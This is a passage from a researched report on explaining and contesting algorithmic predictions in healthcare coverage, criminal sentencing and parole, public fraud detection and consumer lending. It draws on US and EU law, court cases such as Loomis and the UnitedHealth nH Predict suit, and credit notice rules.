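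The January guidance relaxed the 2022 version, which treated a risk score for a specific disease as a reason to regulate the software. The FDA no longer intends to enforce device requirements when only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the software meets every other condition. One example is a program that predicts future heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. A program that predicts heart problems in the next 24 hours is still subject to regulation.

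*A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) notes that the FDA made its main revision on 6 January without seeking public comment, which is unusual for changes of this size. The agency made only a minor correction in the 29 January version. According to Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026), the agency moved its restriction on urgent decisions from the third condition to the fourth but still has not explained when a decision counts as time-critical.

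Rules written for companies are poorly suited to hospitals that build their own models. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* reports that Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, wants Congress to create separate rules for models that academic medical centres develop and use themselves.

### Medical AI in Europe

The EU has no equivalent exemption for advice that a doctor can review. Under its Medical Device Regulation, software that provides information for diagnosis or treatment decisions generally needs an assessment by an independent body before sale. The AI Act adds duties for devices that need this assessment, including ensuring that users can interpret the output well enough to use it properly. The Digital Omnibus postponed these duties until August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

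The right to an explanation in Article 86 of the AI Act will not help most patients. It applies to a list of uses that includes emergency triage, but a diagnostic model is not on the list merely because it is a medical device. A patient may still have rights under the GDPR, but its rules on solely automated decisions usually do not apply when a doctor considers a model's output and then makes a real decision.

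The EU's new Product Liability Directive could matter more to injured patients. It covers products, including software, that enter the EU market after 9 December 2026. A patient must show that a product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the developer was careless. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if it refuses. They can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the patient shows that the defect or link is likely. A developer that cannot explain its model may therefore be in a weaker position than the patient.

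### Insurers that predict how much care a patient needs

The best-known US lawsuit over predictions in healthcare concerns payment rather than diagnosis. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026) describes the case of Gene Lokken, who broke his leg and ankle in 2022 at age 91. His insurer, UnitedHealthcare, paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped. His family paid for almost a year of further care until he died. His estate and other plaintiffs sued in November 2023.

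The lawsuit concerns nH Predict, a program that compares a patient with a database of about six million others and estimates how many days of care the patient will need. UnitedHealth says the program is a guide and does not make coverage decisions. But Potter, a former insurance executive who now criticises the industry, says internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1 per cent of the program's estimates, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. For a 20-day estimate, 1 per cent is about five hours. Employees under that pressure would have little freedom to follow a doctor's advice over the program's estimate.

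Explaining the program's arithmetic would not show whether the insurer was right to stop paying. Even if similar patients stayed for 19 days on average, that figure describes past care, which depended partly on what insurers were willing to pay for. It also does not show that a particular patient has recovered.

The complaint alleges that only about 0.2 per cent of patients appealed their denials, and that about 90 per cent of the appealed denials were overturned. The 90 per cent figure may not be the program's error rate, as many reports call it, because patients with strong cases may be more likely to appeal. If the 0.2 per cent is treated as a share of denials, 100,000 denials would lead to 200 appeals and 180 reversals. The reversals would show that 180 denials were mistakes, but the other 99,800 denials would not have been examined.

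Potter reports that private Medicare plans denied 3.2 million requests for advance approval of care in 2023. Patients appealed about 12 per cent of the denials and won more than 80 per cent of those appeals, so insurers or reviewers reversed at least about 9.6 per cent of all denials. These figures cover all requests, including those that involved no algorithm.

In February 2025 the judge in the UnitedHealth case dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. Two claims survived, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith and fair dealing that the law implies in contracts. They rest partly on policy documents that told members that clinical staff and doctors would make coverage decisions. Potter reports that the plaintiffs have since forced the company to turn over internal information, and the case was ongoing in late September 2026. Humana faces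 a similar class action over the same program. Cigna is defending a separate case over a system that allegedly let its doctors deny claims in batches, at about one a second.

Federal guidance from 2024 allows private Medicare plans to use algorithms but requires them to base decisions on the individual patient's circumstances. A California law in force since 2025 requires a doctor or other qualified professional to make any denial based on medical necessity. Neither rule achieves much if the professional just approves the program's answer. A regulator could check by giving independent doctors a random sample of denials, including those nobody appealed, without showing them the program's estimate. The share they would have approved would measure the error rate much better than appeals do. Comparing that share across employees would show whether any of them were exercising their own judgement.

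## Accountability in criminal courts and public agencies

Government agencies also use predictions, sometimes to decide whether a person stays in prison. A prisoner cannot take the case to a different parole board, so the law requires public bodies to justify many of their decisions, whether or not they used software to make them.

### Why public decisions need reasons

The Fourteenth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids states from taking a person's life, liberty or property without due process of law. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal court in Texas said this rule aims to treat people fairly and to prevent mistakes. A public school district that plans to dismiss a teacher must therefore give its reasons in enough detail for the teacher to show any error in them. An explanation can serve one of these aims without serving the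 other. In the Dublin experiment described earlier, people trusted a court more after any explanation, including one that could not have helped them find a mistake.

Reasons also make appeals possible. Appeal judges in Wisconsin check whether the trial judge explained the sentence, based it on facts in the record and avoided improper grounds such as race, rather than sentencing the defendant afresh. Recorded reasons help people check for equal treatment too, because a defendant sent to prison can compare the reasons for that sentence with those in a similar case that ended in probation.

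### A secret score at sentencing

Wisconsin prosecutors accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. Loomis denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without the owner's consent. The judge received a background report with scores from COMPAS, the risk assessment tool discussed earlier. COMPAS rated Loomis high risk on all three of its scales, which cover reoffending before trial, reoffending in general and violent reoffending.

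The report included a note that the scores were not meant to determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, but the prosecutor cited them as factors in sentencing. The judge mentioned the scores, the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record under supervision when ruling out probation, and imposed six years in prison and five under supervision.

Loomis could see the scores and 21 questions with the answers on file, such as how many times police had arrested him (12). He could not see how COMPAS weighted the answers, because its developer, Northpointe, treated the method as a trade secret. The two sides disagreed about how COMPAS used his sex. Loomis argued that it counted being male as a risk factor, while the state said it only compared each person with others of the same sex.

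In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence. It reasoned that Loomis could check the answers on file and argue that other facts showed the scores were wrong. It accepted the use of sex as a factor in the scores because ignoring it would make them less accurate for both men and women.

The ruling lets judges consider COMPAS scores when deciding whether to divert a low-risk offender from prison, whether someone can live safely under supervision, and what conditions to set. Judges cannot use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. A score also cannot be the deciding factor on supervision, and the judge must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. These limits are hard to apply because an offender whom a judge considers too dangerous to supervise will usually go to prison.

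The justices also required a written warning with every set of scores. It must inform judges that:

- Northpointe has used trade secrecy to withhold how it weights the factors and calculates the scores.
- The scores come from data about groups, so they can identify high-risk groups but not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised the question of whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk.
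- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, nobody has finished validating it for Wisconsin, and such tools need constant monitoring as populations change.
- Northpointe designed it for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

A judge who reads these warnings knows to be careful but still cannot tell whether a particular defendant's score of 8 should have been a 5. Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but wrote separately that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem. The justices had repeatedly asked both sides how it worked and received few answers, yet the majority refused to let Northpointe submit a brief.

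The trial judge had said at a later hearing that the sentence would have been exactly the same without COMPAS, and the justices relied on this statement. Loomis had no way to check it, and a judge influenced by the score might sincerely deny that it had mattered. In June 2017 the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

### One wrong answer on a parole form

In *Code of Silence* (Washington Monthly, 2017), Rebecca Wexler, then a Legal Aid Society lawyer in New York, describes another COMPAS case. Glenn Rodríguez was 16 when he took part in an armed robbery in which an employee died. By July 2016 he had spent 26 years in custody, the last ten without a disciplinary infraction. The parole board still refused to release him, citing his high COMPAS score for prison misconduct.

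A staff member had answered yes to question 19 on the form, "Does this person appear to have notable disciplinary issues?" Rodríguez believed the answer should have been no, but he could not calculate how much it mattered because of Northpointe's secrecy. He compared forms with other prisoners and found one whose answers matched his except on that question. Staff then reassessed another prisoner, changing only that answer from yes to no, and the man's score fell from 8 to 1 on a ten-point scale.

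The prisoners could not run the model themselves, so they did the equivalent of a what-if test by comparing real people's forms. The comparison persuaded the prison's rehabilitation coordinator, who wrote in September that the answer should be changed before the next hearing, but nobody changed it. Rodríguez went back to the board in January 2017 with the same high score, and this time the commissioners released him.

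The form had a separate entry for a prisoner's official disciplinary record, so question 19 added only an employee's opinion. COMPAS factored that opinion into a score that the board could easily mistake for an objective measurement.

### Teachers who could not check their scores

From 2011 to 2015, Houston's school district rated teachers partly by how much their students' test results had improved compared with the state average. The software company SAS calculated a score for each teacher, and that score divided by its standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty, determined the teacher's rating on this measure. Anyone below −2 fell into the lowest of five categories, so teachers at −1.99 and −2.01 received different ratings even though the difference between their results was meaningless. The district aimed to retain no more than 15 per cent of the teachers it rated ineffective.

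SAS kept its software secret even from the school district, which did not check the scores. The teachers' expert could not reproduce the scores, despite having far more access to the code than any teacher would. Correcting one teacher's data also meant paying to repeat the analysis for the whole district, which could change other teachers' scores.

In May 2017 Magistrate Judge Stephen Smith refused to dismiss the teachers' due process claim. Smith relied on an earlier case in which two air traffic controllers lost their jobs over drug tests and could not challenge the results because the urine samples no longer existed. A description of the laboratory's general methods was not enough, because the controllers needed to test the samples. Smith wrote that SAS could keep its secrets, but that if secret scores were incompatible with due process, the remedy was to overturn the district's policy.

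Smith dismissed the teachers' other claims, including that the scores had no rational connection to good teaching, because the Constitution allows governments to use blunt tools. The remaining claim, about whether teachers could verify the calculation, was never decided at trial. Education Week (2017) reported a settlement that October. According to AFT, the teachers' national union, the district agreed to restrict its use of the scores and pay $237,000 towards legal costs.

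The Wisconsin and Texas courts disagreed less than the results suggest, because the facts of the cases differed. Loomis had the answers used to calculate his scores, and the judge gave other reasons for the sentence. The teachers lacked most of the data used to calculate their scores, and the district had made a low score alone a reason for dismissal.

### A simple fraud model that nobody could inspect

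The Dutch government used a system called SyRI to search for benefit and tax fraud. It could combine 17 categories of data from different public bodies. If the result suggested a high risk of fraud, the labour inspectorate could issue a risk report about the person. The report stayed on a register for up to two years, and officials had no duty to tell the person about it.

Civil society groups argued in court that SyRI used advanced self-learning methods. The government replied that it was a "simple decision tree" that gave points for each warning sign and excluded anyone whose total fell below a threshold. But it refused to disclose the signs or the points, because people might change their behaviour to avoid detection. The Hague District Court (2020) therefore could not verify the government's description or assess the risk of bias against poor people or immigrants, even though the government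 had used SyRI only in areas it regarded as problem districts.

The judges accepted that fighting fraud could justify some intrusion into private life, but they found the law behind SyRI too opaque to comply with the European Convention on Human Rights, and the law lost its binding force. They did not decide whether SyRI also broke the GDPR's rules on automated decisions. The government did not appeal, according to Privacy First, one of the groups that brought the case.

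The government's worry about evasion was reasonable for warning signs that are easy to hide. But that worry better justifies withholding the formula from the public than from judges, who could have examined it in confidence.

### What an interpretable model would have changed

A more recent dispute concerns a risk score whose main features are publicly known. ProPublica's *An algorithm deemed this nearly blind 70-year-old prisoner a ‘moderate risk.’* (2025) describes a Louisiana law that bars thousands of prisoners from early release because of a score called TIGER. Calvin Alexander had taken anger management classes, learned a trade and kept a clean disciplinary record, but a moderate score made him ineligible for parole. TIGER uses facts that prisoners cannot change and gives no credit for rehabilitation. Civil rights lawyers argue that the law may be unconstitutional.

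The table considers what would have happened if each agency had used a simple formula and published it.

| Case | Main obstacle | Likely effect of a simple, published formula |
|---|---|---|
| Loomis | Secret weights | He could have seen how his sex counted, but the judge's other reasons would have remained |
| Rodríguez | A wrong answer that staff did not correct | He could have proved sooner that the answer mattered, but staff would still have had to correct it |
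| Houston teachers | A secret calculation and missing data | They would still have needed other students' results to check their scores |
| SyRI | Secrecy and no duty to notify people | Publication would have helped, and the government said the model was already simple |
| Alexander | A law that makes the score decisive | None, unless the published formula revealed an error in his score |

Rodríguez had the most to gain from knowing the weight of question 19. If he had known it before his first hearing, he might have had the answer corrected in time and gone home six months earlier.

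Complexity was a serious obstacle only in Houston, where the software used many layers of calculation. COMPAS would apparently be readable if its owner published it, and it is about as accurate as a three-rule list. These cases are therefore weak evidence that prediction-only training produces models nobody can explain, but they are much better evidence for giving people their data, a way to correct it and a chance to test the model. Even with an unreadable neural network, Rodríguez could have proved his point if he had been allowed to change one answer and rerun the model.

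### Why legislators ask for documents instead of explanations

*Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* examined five laws, proposals and guidelines, and concluded that technical explanations are often "too complex, too uncertain, and too restricted" for policy. Regulators with few staff cannot realistically evaluate them. These explanations seldom provide a clear pass or fail that a regulator can defend. They also cover only a small part of a system, which includes the data and how officials use the output.

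A 2019 Idaho law lets the public inspect all the data and documents used to build pretrial tools that predict whether defendants will reoffend or miss court, and it bars developers from claiming trade secrecy. A dispute over a score from COMPAS, a risk assessment tool, partly inspired the law. The original bill would also have banned tools that were not "free from bias", but witnesses pointed out that definitions of fairness conflict and asked who would pay for testing for bias. Legislators disagreed about whether Idaho had a problem at all, but they agreed on disclosure, and the amended bill passed almost unanimously.

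Disclosure leaves defence lawyers, researchers and campaigners to check the tools. More than three years later, the law's effect was hard to measure. One national group had used it to obtain records, but the Idaho organisations consulted for the study had no ongoing project devoted to these tools.

### The case against deciding by prediction

Some critics would object to Louisiana's law even if every prisoner could calculate their own score. In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) examine systems that use machine learning to predict a person's future and decide how to treat that person based on the prediction. They found 47 possible examples and studied eight of the most consequential, including COMPAS. They argue, for seven reasons, that these systems do not live up to their developers' claims of accuracy, fairness and efficiency.

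| Objection | Example |
|---|---|
| A good prediction may not lead to a good decision | Setting higher bail for people likely to reoffend can make them more likely to reoffend |
| The recorded outcome differs from what matters | Developers use arrests to stand in for crimes, and police arrest some groups more readily |
| The training data do not match the place of use | In some places that use one pretrial tool, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in its training data |
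| Nobody can predict people's lives accurately | COMPAS, with 137 inputs, is about as accurate as a formula with two |
| Technical changes cannot remove unequal error rates | Black defendants who do not reoffend are more likely than white ones to have high COMPAS scores |
| Proper appeals use up the promised savings | Dutch authorities wrongly accused 30,000 parents of benefit fraud, often because of incorrect data, and the parents had no recourse |
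| People adapt to the score | A proposed rule for allocating kidneys would have given patients less reason to protect their own |

On the first objection, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues argue that some policy decisions need only a prediction. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella needs to know the chance of rain, and carrying it will not affect the weather. Wang and colleagues reply that they found no real policy problem of this kind. Bail clearly does not qualify, because a defendant who is jailed can lose a job, which changes the risk that the judge was trying to predict.

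The fifth objection follows from arithmetic. Suppose a tool assesses 1,000 defendants in each of two groups, and police later rearrest 500 people in the first group and 200 in the second. In both groups, the tool gives a high-risk label to 60 per cent of the people who are later rearrested, and 60 per cent of the people with that label are rearrested. The first group then has 300 correct labels and 200 wrong ones, so 40 per cent of the 500 people who are not rearrested were labelled high risk. The second group has 120 correct labels and 80 wrong ones, so 10 per cent of the 800 people who are not rearrested were labelled high risk.

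The developer could lower the first group's figure to 10 per cent without changing what the label means, but only by labelling 125 people instead of 500. The label would then cover only 75 of the 500 people whom police rearrest. Someone has to choose which inequality to accept, because the data do not determine which is preferable.

Wang and colleagues conclude that agencies should treat such systems as illegitimate unless the developer can justify them. That burden is reasonable for a company selling a tool for use in prisons, but several of the objections apply equally to people. A judge deciding on bail also predicts the future from incomplete facts, and the arithmetic of unequal error rates applies to any imperfect prediction.

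### How human judgement compares

Psychologists have compared experts' predictions with those of simple formulas since the mid-twentieth century. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (2025) cites a 2006 review of 56 years of this research. In the review's most rigorous comparisons, formulas were about 13 per cent more accurate than mental health professionals.

In 2018 Kleinberg and colleagues studied bail decisions in New York City. They estimated that an algorithm could cut missed court dates by up to 25 per cent without jailing more people, or jail up to 42 per cent fewer people without increasing missed dates. These figures come from a simulation. Nobody can observe whether jailed defendants would have returned to court, so the researchers inferred it from similar defendants whom more lenient judges released.

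Wang and colleagues cite contrary evidence from 2018, when Julia Dressel and Hany Farid found that online volunteers with little or no legal expertise predicted rearrest as well as COMPAS. Zhiyuan Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2020 and got the same result, but also found that algorithms beat people on three other sets of records. The algorithms' lead was especially large when participants did not learn after each answer whether they had been right. Judges rarely get feedback this quickly, so the later experiment is the better guide to courts.

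Human decisions are also hard to explain. No one could rerun the judge's decision in the Loomis case without the COMPAS scores to see whether the sentence changed, whereas anyone with access to a model can change one input and compare the results. A formula also treats identical records the same way, while two judges may not. But a judge can consider a fact that the form has no space for, as the parole board did at Rodríguez's second hearing.

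Parole boards can use their discretion to deny release to prisoners with low risk scores. San Quentin News' *Prisons block artificial intelligence use for parole suitability* mentions a 2023 study by the Vera Institute of Justice, a research and reform group, which examined 168 parole hearing transcripts and found that most of the people denied parole had low COMPAS scores. The boards may have had good reasons, since risk is not the only consideration, but a better score would not have helped these prisoners.

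Agencies can also choose a short points formula openly, publish it and let officials depart from it if they record their reasons. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that such formulas, when well designed, can be about as accurate as machine learning. Publishing the formula would expose an error like the one in Rodríguez's file, but arrests would still be a poor measure of crime.

To meet the burden that Wang and colleagues propose, a court system would have to compare its tool with its own judges. It could randomly assign cases to judges who see the score and judges who do not, then compare days in jail, missed court dates and new arrests for each racial group. It should also record how often judges depart from the score.

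## Accountability in lending and banking

US lenders had to give reasons for refusing credit long before they used machine learning. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), which dates from the 1970s, a lender that refuses an application must send an adverse action notice that either states the specific reasons or tells the applicant how to get them. This duty applies to private companies, unlike the due process rules that protected the Houston teachers.

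### What the notice must contain

Regulation B puts the Act into practice, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, maintains it. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official commentary on the notices, gives lenders 30 days to respond once an application is complete. The reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored, and the lender can't omit any principal reason. Telling applicants only that their score was too low isn't enough. The regulation doesn't fix the number of reasons, but according to the commentary, more than four are unlikely to help.

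Lenders must give the real reason for a decision, not a more convenient one. If the age of an applicant's car counted against them, the lender must say so in the notice, even if the applicant can't see how it relates to repaying a loan. Nor can lenders just tick the nearest reason on a sample form. Under the regulation's notes on those forms, reproduced by CustomsMobile, a lender that considers only references from banks must write "insufficient bank references", not "insufficient credit references".

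Regulation B therefore requires reasons to be faithful, but it requires little detail. A lender need not describe how or why a factor hurt the application, so a notice may give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that it was too short. Such notices can mislead applicants. The German credit model described earlier refused one applicant who would have been approved for a slightly larger loan. A notice that gave "amount requested" as the reason would have been accurate, but the applicant would probably have reapplied for less.

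A second law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires lenders to disclose any credit score they used and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if one of them is the number of recent inquiries. Disclosing those factors does not satisfy ECOA, because they explain the score rather than the refusal.

### How attributions become reasons

A lender with a complicated model usually produces the reasons by software, in four steps:

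1. Calculate how much each input raised or lowered the applicant's score, compared with some baseline.
2. Discard the inputs that helped the applicant.
3. Combine related inputs into a single reason, such as "late payments".
4. Put the largest reasons on the notice.

The lender has to choose the baseline in the first step. The commentary allows the lender to compare the applicant with either the average of all applicants or the average of those who scored at or slightly above the pass mark. The table applies both baselines to an invented scorecard on which applicants need 60 points to pass.

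| Factor | This applicant | Average of all applicants | Shortfall | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 14 | 25 | 11 | 16 | 2 |
| Debts compared with income | 12 | 18 | 6 | 19 | 7 |
| Recent credit applications | 8 | 12 | 4 | 11 | 3 |
| Age of oldest account | 10 | 8 | −2 | 8 | −2 |
| Savings | 8 | 7 | −1 | 7 | −1 |
| Total | 52 | 70 | 18 | 61 | 9 |

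If the bank gives two reasons, they are late payments and debts under the first baseline, and debts and recent credit applications under the second. Late payments are the main reason under the first baseline but aren't listed under the second, because people who barely pass also tend to have late payments and make up for them with low debts. The applicant's record and the bank's formula are the same in both cases.

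For a model that only adds up points, these shortfalls are the SHAP attributions with the sign reversed, so a lender that uses SHAP has to make the same choice. The commentary also allows any other method whose results are substantially similar to those of either accepted method. This standard is loose because the two accepted methods can disagree.

Two explanation methods can also disagree when they use the same baseline. Suppose another bank's model starts with a 2 per cent risk of default and adds 6 percentage points for late payments. It adds another 16 points if the applicant has high debts, many recent credit applications or both. The bank refuses anyone above 20 per cent, so it refuses an applicant with all three problems, whose risk is 24 per cent. If the baseline is someone with none of the problems, SHAP assigns 8 points each to the debts and the applications and 6 to the late payments.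 A two-reason notice based on SHAP would therefore leave out the late payments. A method that removes one problem at a time would identify only the late payments, because removing them lowers the risk to 18 per cent, while removing either of the others leaves it at 24.

A counterfactual explanation would identify the late payments, because without them the risk would fall to 18 per cent and the bank would approve the loan. Paying off the debts alone would not lower the risk, because the recent applications would still add the full 16 points. Both explanations describe the model correctly, but an applicant who relied on the notice could spend a year paying off debts and still be refused.

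In both examples, three reasons would have covered every factor that counted against the applicant. With 30 inputs, even four reasons may leave out something important. If banks had to choose one method in advance, record it and use it for every applicant, they at least could not switch methods to get more acceptable reasons.

In 2022 FinRegLab, a US research organisation, and researchers at Stanford University tested how well such methods work on credit models, using freely available tools and products from seven companies. Some reliably identified inputs that had driven a refusal, but no tool was best at every task. FinRegLab's *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models in Consumer Credit Underwriting*, published in April 2026, therefore describes how lenders can check whether an explanation method is reliable for their model and purpose. It grew out of discussions with banks in a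 working group that FinRegLab co-chaired under a federal bank regulator's project. The framework describes practice and has no official endorsement, so it is not binding.

The framework also describes a cautious way to introduce machine learning, in which lenders run the new model only on applications that a traditional model has declined. In FinRegLab's earlier simulations, machine learning raised approval rates by as much as 4 per cent at risk thresholds that mainstream lenders would probably use, which suggests why lenders want the new models. At 2023 levels, that increase would mean about two million more credit card accounts and 150,000 more mortgages.

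### The consumer bureau's circulars

The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) said that lenders had to give specific reasons for refusing credit, even if their model was too complicated for them to identify those reasons. A footnote added that post hoc explanations only approximate a model, and that lenders had to be able to validate those approximations, which might be impossible for less interpretable models.

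Under the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023–03* (2024), lenders that use AI could not rely on the checklist in the sample forms if the listed reasons failed to describe the real ones specifically and accurately. For example, a lender that cut someone's credit limit because of where they shopped would probably have to say more than "purchasing history". Rohit Chopra, then the bureau's director, said in a statement quoted in The Financial Brand's *Banks* that there was "no special exemption for artificial intelligence".

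On 12 May 2025, under new leadership, the bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents (SBA Office of Advocacy, *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions*, 2025). They included the 2022 circular (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*) and the 2023 one (PYMNTS, *CFPB Halts Enforcement of 67 Guidance Documents Pending Review*). According to the withdrawal notice, the decision was "not necessarily final", but the bureau was not to enforce the documents or rely on them in the meantime (quoted in America's Credit Unions, *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB*).

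The duty to give reasons survived because it comes from the Act and Regulation B, which the bureau cannot repeal by withdrawing a circular. In an August 2026 response to Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee, the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2026) stated that federal law already requires lenders to explain adverse decisions, including those made with AI. The main conclusion of the 2022 circular also follows from the regulation, since a lender that can't identify the factors its model used can't describe them accurately. Losing the footnote matters more because it was the bureau's clearest warning about post hoc explanations. Without it, a lender has more room to argue that an untested approximation is good enough.

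The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule that took effect on 21 July, removed liability for disparate impact but didn't change Regulation B's rules on notices. Under disparate impact, a lending practice can be unlawful if it harms one group more than others without sufficient business need, even if the lender didn't intend the harm. According to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, the rule also narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants and added conditions for credit programmes aimed at disadvantaged groups. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) reports that the bureau adopted the rule as proposed, although most of the roughly 64,500 comments it received were opposed.

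An adverse action notice describes only one refusal, so an applicant who reads "age of oldest account" cannot tell whether that factor excludes one ethnic group far more often than another. Finding out requires comparing results across many applicants. According to KPMG (2026), the bureau reasons that the words "on the basis of" do not refer to the effects of an action. Courts may reject that reading, because since 2024 they have not had to defer to an agency's interpretation of a statute.

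### Guidance for banks and their examiners

Bank supervisors worry instead that a bad model could cost a bank money or lead it to break the law. From 2011, US supervisors used joint guidance to tell banks how to develop, test and control their models. On 17 April 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, announced replacement guidance in its *Model Risk Management* (2026). It issued the new guidance with the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation.

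The new guidance covers a model's conceptual soundness (whether its design and assumptions make sense) and its results in use. A bank that follows it has to understand something about how its credit model works. But the guidance sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticise a bank for failing to comply with it. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It excludes generative AI, which produces text and other content, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks on its own.

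The OCC published *Super Intelligence* (2026), also known as Bulletin 2026-54, on 4 November. "Super intelligence" is the US government's current term for all AI. The bulletin introduced a framework for bank examiners that covers credit decisions, among other uses. The OCC intends it mainly for generative and agentic AI and leaves other models to the April guidance. The April guidance would therefore apply to a bank that scores applicants with several hundred decision trees, while the November bulletin would apply to a bank that uses a language model to read loan files.

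Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists explainability, the consequences of a decision and whether the bank can reverse it among the factors a bank may consider when it rates the risk of a use. According to the framework, an opaque system may make an outcome harder to explain, but banks keep their existing legal obligations and gain no new ones. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against the framework.

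| US source | What it requires or advises about explanation | Can anyone enforce it? |
|---|---|---|
| ECOA and Regulation B | Specific, accurate principal reasons for each refusal | Yes, regulators and applicants can |
| 2022 and 2023 circulars | Complexity does not excuse vague or inaccurate reasons | Not since May 2025, but the law they interpreted still applies |
| April 2026 guidance | Banks should check that a model's design makes sense | No |
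| November 2026 framework | Explainability is one possible factor in rating risk | No |

Better Markets, which campaigns for stricter financial regulation, criticised the framework later in November. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026) reports the group's complaint that the framework does not address the risk of AI rejecting creditworthy people without a clear reason. Evan LeFlore, who directs the group's work on AI, asked how a bank could call its processes credible if it couldn't explain a refusal. This is a fair criticism of supervision, because neither 2026 document sets a standard for explanations. Borrowers still have some protection, because ECOA requires lenders to give reasons for a refusal whatever the OCC tells its examiners.

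Phillip Basil, another director at Better Markets, objected that the framework omits the principle that a bank's board and senior managers are ultimately responsible for its risks. The framework mentions them only to suggest that they "may" take steps such as naming accountable executives. Basil also called the framework inconsistent about whether AI is a separate category of risk, and the text supports this. It tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate category and says banks need not define how much AI risk they will accept, but it also suggests that boards may define this.

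The week before, Better Markets had called for a guaranteed explanation of every adverse credit decision made with AI and for independent audits of lending models. The guarantee largely repeats existing law. Audits would add more, because an applicant who receives a notice cannot check whether the stated reasons are the ones the model used.

### Action by states

States can act where federal agencies do not. In 2024 Colorado passed a law on AI systems that play a substantial part in important decisions, including decisions about loans. In addition to the principal reasons required in the federal notice, lenders would have had to disclose how far and in what way the AI contributed and what kinds of data it used. Applicants could have corrected wrong data and appealed, with human review where technically feasible. Only the state's attorney general could have enforced the law. Legislators postponed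 it to June 2026 and have since re-enacted it in a new form.

Massachusetts has applied existing laws to a lender's use of a model. In July 2025 its attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest Operations, a student loan company. The state alleged that one input to the company's model, the average default rate at an applicant's college, put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage. It also alleged that the company had given some applicants inaccurate reasons for refusing them. Because the case was settled, no court tested the allegations.

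The two allegations require different evidence. A notice that named the college's default rate could have been accurate even if using that rate was discriminatory. To show discrimination, investigators would need to compare results across groups of applicants. They would need to compare the notices with the rules and scores the lender actually used to show that the stated reasons were inaccurate.

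### Europe's new right for borrowers

The EU's new Consumer Credit Directive, which has applied since 20 November 2026, covers most consumer loans up to €100,000, but not mortgages. When a lender's assessment of creditworthiness involves automated processing of personal data, Article 18 gives borrowers the right to ask for a clear and comprehensible explanation, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision. They can also give their own point of view and ask for a person to review the assessment and the decision.

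The new right requires only that automated processing be involved, so it applies even if a loan officer considered the score and then made the decision. Under the GDPR, a borrower first has to show that the decision was based solely on automated processing, which is why the SCHUFA case had to settle whether a credit score counts as a decision.

*Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (Górski, 2026) argues that the directive also displaces the right to an explanation in Article 86 of the AI Act, because that right applies only where other EU law does not already provide one. If so, the uncertainty about when Article 86 took effect matters less for ordinary consumer loans, though it could still matter for mortgages and other credit outside the directive.

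The directive does not define a sufficient explanation. Górski lists possibilities ranging from a bare statement that the lender used AI to the full set of formulas. In 2023 an Amsterdam appeal court required a company to disclose only the general weights of its factors, not how they had affected one person. General weights can mislead because a model might give income half of the weight on average, while a particular applicant's refusal depended on their credit history. The later Dun & Bradstreet ruling requires an explanation of what the company actually did with the person's data, which points towards individual explanations.

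Article 18 also limits the information lenders may use. The information must be relevant and accurate, concern the borrower's income, expenses and other economic circumstances, and be necessary and proportionate to the loan. Lenders may not take it from social networks. Regulation B requires a lender to tell an applicant that the age of their car counted against them, but not to show them why it is relevant. Under Article 18, a European lender could have to justify using the car's age.

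### Whether lenders should justify refusals instead

Górski thinks lenders should stop sending consumers technical explanations. These explanations began as tools for engineers, and lawyers who tried them in Górski's earlier studies were unsure what to make of highlighted words and numerical weights. A bank that sends a borrower a list of attributions formally complies with the law but tells the borrower nothing they can use, which Górski calls a "regulatory fiction".

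The alternative is a justification, which would set out the facts of the case, the relevant law and contract terms, and an argument from them to the refusal. Górski compares the bank to a judge, who is expected to give reasons that hold up in law, not to describe the firing of neurons or passing moods that led to the verdict. A Polish judge who relies on an expert witness can't simply write that the expert decided the case, and on this view a bank shouldn't be able to justify a refusal by citing only a credit score.

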